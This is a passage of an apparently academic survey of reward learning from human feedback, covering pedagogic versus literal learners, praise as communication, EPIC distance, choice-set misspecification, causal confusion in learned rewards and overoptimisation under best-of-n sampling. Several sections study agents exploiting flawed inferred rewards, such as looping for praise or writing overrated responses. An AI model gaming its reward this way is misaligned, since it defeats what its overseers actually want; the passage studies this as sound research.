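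The simulated teacher knew exactly how the learner reasoned. The best pair of strategies in the office example also assumes that the woman and the robot can coordinate perfectly before she learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is not feasible with real people, but they still expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help a robot learn quickly, even if those demonstrations earn somewhat less reward.

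### Doing and showing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people teach in this way. In their model, a teacher imagines a naive observer who thinks she is only doing the task. She prefers paths that would leave this observer confident of the true reward R:

P(path | R) ∝ P(R | path)^α

The number α measures how strongly she favours the most informative path. The same reasoning applies to teaching by example. Someone explaining what an even number is should give 2, 18 and 202 as examples rather than 2, 2 and 2, although both sets contain only even numbers.

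In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals, and the researchers told them which goal was the right one. People in the "Do" group earned a bonus for reaching it. People in the "Show" group had a partner who did not know the goal, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did after seeing their moves. In a grid where the right goal is up and to the right and a wrong one is in the lower right corner, someone who goes right first seems for most of the way to be heading for the wrong goal, and going up first avoids this confusion.

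For two of the goals, people in the Show group took the route that better revealed their goal an average of 1.82 times in three trials, compared with 1.05 in the Do group. They did so even though anyone who watched to the end would see which goal they reached. On the way to the third goal, the Show group also swerved more often, which the model had not predicted.

The second experiment gave people more to explain. A yellow goal tile was worth 10 points, white tiles were worth nothing, and each of three colours was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were eight possible reward functions. The 58 participants, 29 in each group, knew which colours were safe. The Show group also knew that another person would watch them and apply what they learned to a different grid, and that the points this person earned would be added to the demonstrator's bonus.

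The Do group took efficient routes. The Show group went out of their way to cross several safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones. Some walked back and forth between two safe colours before going to the goal. On average, people in the Show group revisited squares 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the Do group. The two groups won about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles did not lose them any. The experiment therefore shows that people will make an extra effort to teach, but it hardly tests whether they will give up reward to do so.

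Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that people are only doing the task. This assumption was false for the Show group, but the algorithm came closer to the true rewards when it learned from their paths, because the benefit of their teaching outweighed the error from the assumption.

The Show group's paths also helped human observers. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) showed the recorded paths to new participants and asked them which colours were safe. Paths from the Show group multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, which would, for example, raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 86%.

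The researchers also told half of the observers that the person was trying to show them the colours, whether or not this was true. Being told this multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only 1.14, which would raise accuracy from 80% to 82%. But it raised people's confidence by 3.6 points on a scale of 100, slightly more than the 3.3 points from watching someone who really was teaching.

### Planning to change a belief

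The 2016 model chooses among complete paths, so it cannot easily weigh a lost point against a clearer message. In the 2018 model, a teacher values each step at

r + κ × (increase in the observer's belief in the true reward function)

where r is the ordinary reward for the step and κ is how much she cares about teaching. A second visit to an orange tile is worth a detour only if it still changes the observer's mind. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, call this belief-directed planning, because the teacher treats what the observer believes as one more thing her actions can change, like her position on the grid.

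They fitted the model to the same 58 people from the experiment with coloured tiles. Adding the observer's beliefs to the plan did not significantly improve the fit for the Do group, but greatly improved the fit for the Show group. A model of ordinary planning with more random errors did not explain the detours as well, so the detours were not just carelessness.

A new experiment with 80 people made teaching risky. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player two squares instead of one, and players lost 10 points for landing on a red tile. The jumpers worked three times in four on rounds when they were strong, and one time in four on rounds when they were weak. People in the Show group won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell from their moves if the jumpers were strong or weak.

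The participants who were teaching used the jumpers more than the Do group did, and more of their jumps risked a landing on red. A risky jump can be informative even if it fails, because a sensible person would not try to cross a red tile unless she expected the jumper to work. An observer who only counted how often the jumpers worked would miss this information. People therefore seem to rely on observers to consider what they were trying to do, and they accept some risk of a loss in order to teach, much as CIRL predicts.

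Another 320 people watched the recordings. Watching paths from the Show group more than doubled their odds of answering correctly, but telling them that the player was trying to teach had no detectable effect. The hint may have had little to add because there were only two possible answers.

### Whether a learner should expect to be taught

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare a pedagogic robot, which expects people to teach, with a literal robot, which assumes that people are only doing the task.

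In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both people use the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is forbidden and then sees someone walk on the pavement. A literal robot raises the probability that grass is forbidden to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two thirds. A pedagogic robot raises it to 1, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If the person was literal and grass is allowed, the pedagogic robot has ruled out the truth, and no later observation can correct this. The literal robot's typical mistake is milder. If a pedagogic person keeps to the pavement, the literal robot's confidence is lower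 than it could be, but it reaches 8/9 after three walks and continues to rise with more.

The mistakes matter when the robot has to act. Suppose it can take a shortcut over the grass, which is worth 1 if grass is allowed and costs 0.2 if it is not. If both cases are equally likely and the robot has seen one walk, its average payoffs are:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 0.40 | 0.25 |
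| Pedagogic person | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The literal robot takes the shortcut every time, because a one-third chance of gaining 1 outweighs a two-thirds chance of losing 0.2. The pedagogic robot takes it only after seeing someone on the grass. This policy is ideal if the person is teaching, but it misses half of the good opportunities if she is not.

Milli and Dragan prove that the worst combination is always a pedagogic robot with a literal person. Let U(H, R) be the payoff that the person and the robot share, with H₀ and R₀ for the literal versions and H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones. The proof takes three lines:

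1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person.

It follows that U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), so a robot that mistakes a teacher for someone who is just doing the task does at least as well as one that makes the opposite mistake. This holds for any task in which the person and the robot share a payoff. The person doesn't have to teach perfectly, as long as her teaching does not make a literal robot do worse.

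The proof compares the two mistakes but does not establish how often each will happen. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot has the higher average payoff if more than 60% of people teach. An engineer who knows the users well might reasonably choose it, but the literal robot would be safer otherwise.

### What happened with real teachers

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected with the coloured tiles. Each robot had to guess which of the eight reward functions was the true one. The pedagogic robot should have had an advantage with the Show group, since its model of a teacher used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found to match these demonstrations best.

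When the researchers replaced the people with simulations of the pedagogic model, the pedagogic robot was more accurate than the literal robot. With the real Show group, the literal robot did slightly better. The difference was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that a literal robot is better with people who teach, but it suggests that the pedagogic robot's theoretical advantage may not hold with real teachers. The pedagogic robot did worst of all with the Do group, as the proof predicts.

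One possible explanation is that some people in the Show group did not teach. Milli and Dragan checked which of the two models fit each person better. The literal model fit 89.7% of the Do group better, while the pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of the Show group better. The other 30% were told to teach but acted more like people doing the task.

The researchers then simulated a population in which only 70% of the supposed teachers followed the pedagogic model. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, about ten percentage points lower than when everyone was a teacher, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. They also simulated people who each mixed the two ways of acting from step to step. The pedagogic robot was right 97% of the time when everyone used an equal mixture, but only 90% of the time when the mixture varied between people as much as it had in the data.

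This explains only part of the result, because even at 90% the pedagogic robot would have beaten the literal one. The real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify. They consider this the better argument for the literal robot, since nobody can correct a model for errors they do not know about.

The human observers in the 2018 experiment did slightly better when they believed someone was teaching them, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. People may use that information more cautiously than the pedagogic robot does, or they may draw on knowledge of teachers that the robot's formula leaves out. The studies did not test either explanation.

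### Why a better predictor can be a worse guide

Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people did not make it better at inferring the reward. Milli and Dragan gave it a half-and-half mixture of the two models, which predicted the Show group's moves far better than either model alone.

A small example shows that a model can predict behaviour better but reveal the reward less accurately. The example has two possible rewards, A and B, and three possible demonstrations. The data come from three people with reward A and six with reward B.

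| | First demonstration | Second demonstration | Third demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with reward A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People with reward B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, for reward A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, for reward B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, for reward B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the data exactly and gives them four times the probability that model 2 does. Now let a learner use each model to infer the nine rewards from the demonstrations, starting with a 50% probability on each reward. The first demonstration always reveals A, and the third always reveals B, so only the three people who gave the second one matter. Model 1 puts the probability of the correct reward at 1/2 for each of them, or (1/2)³ = 1/8 for all three. Model 2 gives 1/3 for the person with reward A and 2/3 for each of the two with reward B, or 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/27. That is larger than 1/8, so the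 worse predictor is better at inferring the reward. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would make the figure smaller than 1/8 and contradict the claim. This seems to be a slip, since the data support the claim.)

Model 2 does better here because its error cancels out another one. The learner assumes that both rewards are equally common, but in the data B is twice as common as A. With the right prior, model 1 would give 4/27 and model 2 only 16/125, so the accurate model would be better for both purposes. The example shows that correcting one wrong assumption while leaving another in place can make the result worse, but it doesn't show that accurate models are harmful in themselves.

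Even when the prior is correct, the better of two imperfect models at predicting behaviour can also be the worse at inferring reward. Much of what people do reveals nothing about their reward, such as which of two equally short routes they take out of habit. A model can gain a lot of predictive accuracy by getting these details right and still misjudge the few steps that distinguish one reward from another. Engineers could instead train a human model directly on how well it recovers known rewards, but Milli and Dragan note that this is harder to compute.

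### When a literal learner takes the lesson for the goal

The second line of the proof assumes that teaching does not make a literal robot do worse. That depends on which rewards the robot considers possible. Suppose a woman wants to show that orange tiles are safe, so she takes four extra steps on them before going to a goal worth 10. For simplicity, suppose the robot assumes that she had only two options, this loop or the direct route, and that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

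| Reward for a step on orange | Return with the loop | Probability of the loop | Posterior if +1 is ruled out | Posterior if +1 is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.50 | **0.999** | 0.34 |
| +1 | 14 | 0.98 | – | **0.66** |

A learner that knows tiles can only be safe or dangerous draws the right conclusion, but one that also considers a positive reward concludes that she probably likes orange tiles. A robot that optimises this reward would walk around on them for as long as it could. Watching her teach the same lesson ten times would raise the odds of this mistake to more than 800 to one.

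The tests on human demonstrations ruled out this mistake in advance. Milli and Dragan's robots chose among eight reward functions in which coloured tiles were worth either 0 or −2. When Ho and colleagues gave people's paths to a standard IRL algorithm, they let it assign a positive reward only to the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allowed positive rewards throughout, but their simulated teacher took the learner's reasoning into account. The evidence that teaching helps literal learners therefore comes from cases where the learner could not mistake the teacher's emphasis for a sign of positive reward, or where the teacher knew how to avoid causing that mistake.

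This risk is smaller when a person teaches by choosing a route that makes her goal clearer. If she goes up before she goes right, she takes a path that someone who wasn't teaching might also have taken, and the learner only has to notice that it is better evidence for one goal than another. The risk is greater when she does something that would make no sense unless she were teaching, because a literal learner, which assumes she isn't teaching, has to explain the action by her reward.

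### Praise as a message

People also teach with praise and punishment. A learner who takes this feedback literally treats praise as the reward itself. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people give feedback that would work for such a learner.

In their task, people train a virtual dog on a grid of nine squares. The dog starts at the bottom left and should go up twice and then right twice to reach the house, without entering the four garden squares at the bottom right. If its owner praises each correct step (+0.5), scolds each wrong one (−0.5) and gives it a treat instead of praise for the last step into the house (+1), the direct route earns 2.5. But the dog could walk three steps along the path, cut back through the garden to the start and begin again. Each lap has four praised steps, including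 the one out of the garden, and two scolded ones, so it earns 1. A dog that only wants to maximise feedback would therefore keep repeating the lap and never go into the house.

Without discounting, potential shaping cannot create such a loop, because the rewards it adds cancel out over a full lap. An owner who wanted to use praise as an incentive could get a similar result by praising intermediate steps less or punishing entry into the garden more.

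In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on 24 single steps, each by a different dog, using a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. For 36 of them, the feedback around at least one loop added up to more than zero, so a dog could keep gaining reward by repeating it. The average feedback for the lap through the garden was +1.20. Most of them could not have thought that dogs would find the lap unattractive, since 35 of the 39 said that a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same participants, identified only one whose feedback followed the pattern that suits a reward-maximising dog.

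The form of the feedback made little difference. In a repeat with 80 people, half used only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, and half used only words. Profitable loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second.

The researchers also tested whether people correct the problem once they get to know a particular dog. They had 37 people train one dog for eight days. The dog's moves were fixed in advance, although the participants believed that it was responding to them. It improved until it was perfect on the sixth and seventh days, then walked the lap through the garden on the eighth. People gave it +0.67 on average for the lap. With another 41 people, the dog was perfect for seven days before it walked the lap, and the average was +0.19, which is not significantly different from zero. People do reduce their praise as a learner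 keeps performing well, but slowly. They still praised the correct steps at the end, so other loops may still have produced a positive total reward.

In a third set of experiments, participants trained algorithms that did respond to their feedback. Some algorithms maximised the feedback, and others treated it as a sign of what the teacher wanted. Ho and colleagues conclude that across all three sets people were strongly biased towards using feedback to communicate. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found something similar for punishment in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*. People expected a harmless punishment that conveyed a message to work as well as a harmful one.

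These results agree with the comparison experiment, in which people judged a van's decisions more than the rewards it collected. A person who says "good dog" mostly means that the step was correct, so a learner should not add up her praise as if each instance were worth something to her. Ho and colleagues describe a learner that avoids this by treating the teacher's desired policy as unknown and calculating how probable her feedback would be under each policy she might have in mind. Praise for a second lap through the garden gives this learner no new information.

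This learner also needs a model of the teacher, and people teach in different ways. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants of the first experiment by their feedback, one group of 15 rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the model assumes. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house, and the remaining 8 fell into smaller groups. Most of those 16 had mentioned the house when the researchers asked what the dog should learn, so they had not misunderstood the task. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first, or have assumed that it could tell paths from gardens. A learner that takes their praise to mean "this was the right step" would infer that both directions along the path are correct and would have no reason to prefer the one that leads to the house.

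## Simulations in which the true reward is known

In a simulation, the experimenter writes the true reward and decides which errors the simulated person makes. She therefore knows what the person wants, whereas Ho and colleagues could only guess what people wanted the dog to learn when they praised it for being on the path. She still has to choose how to measure the gap between the inferred reward and the true one.

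### Regret and distance

Most experimenters train a policy on the inferred reward and calculate its regret, the true return lost by following that policy instead of the best one. Regret measures the damage directly, but only in the environment where the experimenter tests the policy. It also doesn't distinguish errors in the inferred reward from the training algorithm's failure to optimise that reward.

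Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed comparing the reward functions themselves. To calculate their measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, an experimenter first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping raises the potential of s′ by 1, the reward for arriving there rises by γ. The average reward for leaving s′ falls by 1, which the formula multiplies by γ, so the two changes cancel. The smaller changes in the other averages cancel too.

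The experimenter then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen mixture of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. *STARC* (2023) gives an equivalent formula for this distance that closely resembles the measure Skalse and Abate used in their proofs. Unlike their measure, EPIC does not depend on a particular environment's transition probabilities, so it treats rewards that differ only by redistribution as different.

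A learned reward can have a small EPIC distance from the true reward but high regret, or a large EPIC distance but low regret. Suppose a robot chooses one of four rooms, and its reward depends only on the room. In the coverage distribution, rooms A, B and C are equally common, but only one step in a thousand leads to room D.

| | A | B | C | D | EPIC distance | Robot's choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
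| True reward | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 0 |
| Inferred reward with B and C swapped | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **0.50** | A | 0 |
| Inferred reward with D overrated | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.06 | D | **2** |

Swapping B and C causes no loss while room A is open, but if someone locks A, the robot will go to C and lose 1. Overrating D barely affects the correlation because D is so rare in the coverage distribution, yet it leads to the largest possible loss.

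Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance does limit the regret:

regret ≤ 16K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

K must be large enough that, for every step, K times the step's share of the coverage distribution is at least the probability that either optimal policy takes that step at a given time. If a robot always enters D, K is at least 1,000, which makes the limit far too high to be useful. A large distance does not guarantee any regret. If the environment moves the robot at random whatever it does, all policies earn the same reward, so no reward function can cause a loss.

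Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where an agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal. A policy trained on the true reward earned −5.2. One trained on a reward inferred from comparisons, whose EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.07, earned −5.6. The researchers also wrote a decoy reward that matched the true one except near a remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. When the coverage distribution came from random movements, the decoy's distance was only 0.02, but a policy trained on the decoy earned −30.4. Adding an expert's movements brought the agent near the spot more often and raised the distance to 0.40.

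Regret could be just as misleading in this maze. Two of the rewards came from a form of IRL that trains a policy and a reward together. Those policies earned −5.4 and −5.1, about as much as the policy trained on the true reward, but policies trained from scratch on the same rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7. The error did show in the rewards' EPIC distances from the true reward, which were 0.57 and 0.78.

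### Mistakes about the options people had

In the room with the rug, a learner that did not know about the chair became almost certain of something false. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studied which mistakes about a person's options do the most harm. In the paper's opening example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because the flashy packaging catches her eye and she never notices the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she considered both infers that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

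Freedman and colleagues classify these mistakes by how the set of options the learner assumes the person had overlaps with her actual set, and by whether her actual set included the best option across both. They leave out cases where she chooses an option outside the assumed set, because the learner could then detect its mistake and switch to a safe policy.

| Options the learner assumes | Was the best option available to her? | Average regret |
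|---|---|---|
| Only some of those she had | Yes | 0.04 |
| All those she had, and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of those she had, and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All those she had, and others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of those she had, and others | No | **2.06** |

The results come from four grids with a goal and patches of lava. The simulated person gave the best demonstration among her options, and the researchers drew 24 random pairs of option sets for each class. They compared each learner with one that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means being wrong about them helped. Median regret was zero in every class. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

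In such a case the learner can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose a woman dislikes lava, but her two routes cross four and five squares of it. She takes the route with four. The learner assigns equal prior probability to lava being worth −1 or +1 per square to her, and assumes β = 1.

| Lava squares on the routes the learner assumes | Probability of her choice if she dislikes lava | Probability if she likes it | Posterior that she likes it |
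|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 (her real options) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0, 2 or 4 | 0.02 | 0.87 | **0.98** |
| 0, 2, 4 or 5 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.94 |

In the second row, her route is the worst of the three for someone who dislikes lava, so the learner infers that she likes lava. The same error occurred in one of the simulations by Freedman and colleagues. The person's route was longer and crossed more lava than any other route the learner considered, so the learner inferred that she wanted a long walk through a lot of lava.

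Mistakes about which options a person has do no harm on average if she would make the same choice from the real set and the assumed set, and if each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair reversed. Suppose the learner loses some return because it assumes set X when she has set Y. If it assumes Y when she has X, it observes the same choice and gains the same amount. This is why the first two averages in the table of results are 0.04 and −0.04. Real engineers may not make both mistakes equally often, and one who always overlooks some of people's options would get the average loss without the matching gain.

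Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because this makes the worst class of mistake less likely, but the learner can still go wrong. In the lava example, adding the five-square route to the learner's list only lowers its confidence in the wrong answer from 98% to 94%. The researchers also simulated a more realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal and so overlooked one that avoided the lava altogether. The learner assumed that she had considered and rejected that route, and the resulting policy lost 0.67.

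### Accurate reward models that produce bad policies

A learner can also fail when the simulated person makes no mistakes and the learner knows what options she has. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues simulated robot arms that had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. They produced movements of varying quality by adding random actions to an expert policy, and used the true reward to decide which of two movements was better. They then trained a neural network to learn a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons.

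| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success after training on the inferred reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

These poor policies received higher inferred rewards than the good policies trained on the true reward. The training algorithm had therefore optimised the inferred rewards successfully, and the poor performance came from errors in those rewards.

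In the feeding task, most training movements approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a smaller absolute distance. In simplified form, if the spoon is d centimetres in front of the mouth, the true reward is −|d| and the inferred reward is −d. Both are −20 when the spoon is 20 cm in front, but when it is 20 cm behind (d = −20), the true reward is still −20 and the inferred reward is +20. The robot therefore moves the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. The held-out comparisons came from the same kinds of movement as the training data, so they could not reveal the problem.

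In the reaching task, high joint speeds were slightly more common in high-reward states, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. The robot folded its arm and spun much faster than in any training movement. In the scratching task, the network put too much weight on the action of two joints, and the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

Removing inputs that played no part in the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved reaching. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the network needed. The scratching policies improved substantially only when Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched the itch, not when they used more comparisons or a larger network.

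Leaving out a relevant input can be just as harmful. When the reward model for feeding could not observe the food, the trained robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. When the reward model could observe the food, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed this information.

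Tien and colleagues then gave the simulated person four kinds of error. She answered with Boltzmann noise, gave more weight to the end of a movement, skipped pairs in which both movements were bad, or gave one wrong answer in ten. Policies became much worse, although accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5%.

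EPIC could be misleading here too. When the researchers used the training data as the coverage distribution, rewards inferred from noisy answers looked closer to the true reward than those inferred from perfect answers, but the order reversed when they instead used the states that the trained policies visited.

This kind of causal confusion can occur without partial identifiability. If a few training movements pass behind the patient's head, unlimited comparisons would distinguish −d from −|d|. But 52,326 comparisons were not enough, and collecting more movements from the front would not help. The learner needs data from the places where the two rewards differ, and those places are hard to predict before a policy has exploited the error.

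### Separating causes from correlates in language models

The reward models used for language models can give a response a higher score for features such as length or pleasing phrasing, even when it is no better. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to remove the influence of such features without listing them in advance. Their method, CausalRM, splits the model's representation of a response into a part they call causal and a non-causal part, and calculates the score from the causal part alone. A second network is trained to predict the raters' choices from the non-causal part, while training adjusts the split to make those predictions fail. Other terms in the training objective limit the information in the causal part and require the two parts together to preserve the original representation.

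This objective separates information that predicts a rater's choices from information that doesn't. Spurious features can also predict choices, so the objective does not identify what caused a choice. Support for the method therefore has to come from its test results.

In one test, Yang and colleagues planted a misleading clue by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added the words to 30% of each kind. A standard reward model was 59.2% accurate, 11.4 points lower than without the clue. CausalRM was 70.6% accurate, 1.7 points lower than without the clue.

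They also trained language models to solve mathematical problems, where the true reward is whether the final answer is correct. A model trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of problems like those in the training data, while one trained with the standard reward model solved 67.8% and one trained with the best alternative solved 72.5%. Another alternative, InfoRM, judged comparisons almost as accurately as the standard reward model (66.1% against 67.9%), but the language model trained with it solved only 48.0% of the problems. As in the robot tasks, a reward model's accuracy on comparisons poorly predicted how well the policy trained with it performed.

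### Combining several kinds of feedback

Another possible remedy is to combine kinds of feedback that are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers a single reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. Each kind has its own human model, and the learner multiplies the probabilities from all four. Engineers do not have to choose a weight for each kind, because the weights follow from the reliability assumed in each human model.

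A false assumption about reliability can therefore give one kind of feedback far too much weight. Suppose comparisons favour the true reward over a false one by 20 to 1, and a demonstrator then mistakenly chooses the worse of two actions. Her choice is worth 5 less than the other action under the true reward, and 5 more under the false one. If the learner knows her β is 0.2, the mistake multiplies the odds in favour of the false reward by e^(0.2 × 5), or about 2.7, and the true reward still leads by about 7 to 1. If the learner assumes β is 1, the factor is e^5, or about 148, and the false reward leads by about 7 to 1.

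Baur and colleagues tested such errors in small grids. They made the comparisons or demonstrations noisier than the learner assumed, added noise to the ratings, or changed how readily the simulated person stopped the robot. The learner that used all four kinds of feedback kept at least 90% of its normal score when its assumption about comparisons, ratings or stops was false. Some learners that used only one kind kept as little as 10%.

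The exception was demonstrations, where a false assumption cut the combined learner's score to 38–50% of normal, about the same as false assumptions about all four kinds of feedback at once. The exact figures are uncertain because each averages only ten runs. The learner received only one demonstration, along with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops, so one unreliable demonstration could outweigh all the other feedback.

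The combined learner also had much more feedback than the learners it was compared with. In a separate test with the same total amount of feedback and no false assumptions, one informative kind of feedback often worked better in the grids than a mix of several kinds. Part of the combined learner's robustness may therefore come from the amount of feedback rather than its variety.

Even when the assumptions were correct, good policies did not require an accurate reward. In two of the three grids, the policies trained on all four kinds of feedback scored 100 and 95 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is near-optimal. The EPIC distances of their rewards were 0.48 and 0.52, about the same as for swapping rooms B and C in the earlier example.

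### Asking about what the teaching left out

Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget to keep it away from people. A standard learner would treat the cup's distance from people in her demonstrations as evidence of what she wants. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead have the robot work out which features she neglected and ask her about them.

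The robot detects neglected features from how much each feature varies in the demonstrations, and uses a language model to identify features irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it inferred about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones contribute almost nothing to the reward. It then asks the person to compare pairs of movements, choosing each pair to reduce its remaining uncertainty as much as possible. Most of that uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so the questions focus on them.

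In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, this method scored 13% higher than standard questioning after five comparisons and 11% higher after ten. The largest gain was 31%, after four comparisons. If the robot wrongly classified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded correct information and had to use some of its questions to relearn it.

The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask her to focus on it. When it did this in simulations with one neglected feature, scores rose over the first few comparisons and then declined. Adding these explanations to the standard method eventually made it worse. The simulated person already considered every feature when she compared movements, so an explanation only made her ignore the other features. Her answers then no longer showed how to balance those features against the neglected one.

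Real people benefited more than the simulated person. A likely reason is that people overlook things when they compare two movements, whereas the simulated person was programmed to be inattentive only when she gave demonstrations. In a study with 12 participants, both the explanations and the robot's revised starting assumptions significantly improved the inferred reward after ten comparisons, and they worked best together. Participants also found the comparisons easier with an explanation. The researchers told the robot which feature was neglected, so the study did not test whether it could identify that feature itself.

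Every simulated person errs only in ways the experimenter thought of. Freedman and colleagues accept that people do not choose from randomly selected sets of routes, and Baur and colleagues expect real feedback to contain biases and inconsistencies that their generated feedback lacked. Differences like these between simulated and real people can change which method looks better, as happened when Milli and Dragan tested their pedagogic robot on real teachers.

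## Optimising an inferred reward, in theory and experiment

An inferred reward can be nearly right on average and still cause a large loss when a machine optimises it. The machine searches for the behaviour with the highest score, and some behaviour scores highly because the reward function overrates it. A harder search finds more of this behaviour. Overrating is most likely where the learner had little data to correct it.

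### How a small average error becomes a large loss

Suppose half of a language model's responses are good, worth 1 to the user, and the rest are poor, worth 0. One response in a hundred is poor but written in an unusual style that was rare in the reward model's training data, and the reward model scores it 2. It scores everything else correctly, so its average error is only 0.02.

A simple way to optimise this score is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. That response is good if at least one of the n is good and none is overrated. The probability of this is 0.99ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ.

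| Responses per prompt (n) | Average score of the chosen response | Chance that it is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 50% |
| 6 | 1.04 | **93%** |
| 30 | 1.26 | 74% |
| 100 | 1.63 | 37% |
| 500 | 1.99 | 0.7% |

A little optimisation raises the true reward a lot, but beyond n = 6 the true reward falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. A policy trained to maximise the score without any limit would write only overrated responses.

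Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that low training error does not guarantee low regret unless the average error is small enough, and how small depends on the data. In the example, a poor response in the unusual style can overtake a good one only if the errors in their two scores total at least 1, which adds at least 0.01 to the average error. An average error below 0.01 would therefore rule out the problem. If the unusual style made up one response in a million, the average error would have to be below 0.000001. So whatever average error a developer is willing to accept, a disastrous mistake could still be possible under some distribution of data.

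Measuring accuracy on comparisons is no better at revealing the problem, as Tien and colleagues found with the robot arms they trained. In the example, the reward model misjudges a random pair of responses only when one is good and the other is overrated, which happens 1% of the time.

An error in a single state can be enough to make an agent that optimises the inferred reward behave badly. In one version of the stepping-stone environment of Marklund and colleagues, the inferred reward is wrong only on the stepping stone. Suppose it values that state at 5 instead of −1, the goal is worth 100, and each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds 1% of the time. Under the best policy for the true reward, the agent spends only one step in 102 on the stepping stone, so the average error over its steps is about 0.06. An agent that optimises the inferred reward still stays on the stepping stone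 forever.

### Proxies that leave something out

A reward function can also omit something people value, either because nobody thought to include it or because the data did not reveal it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when such an omission is harmful. In their model, the state of the world consists of several attributes that compete for limited resources, and a person always prefers more of each. A robot optimises a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes.

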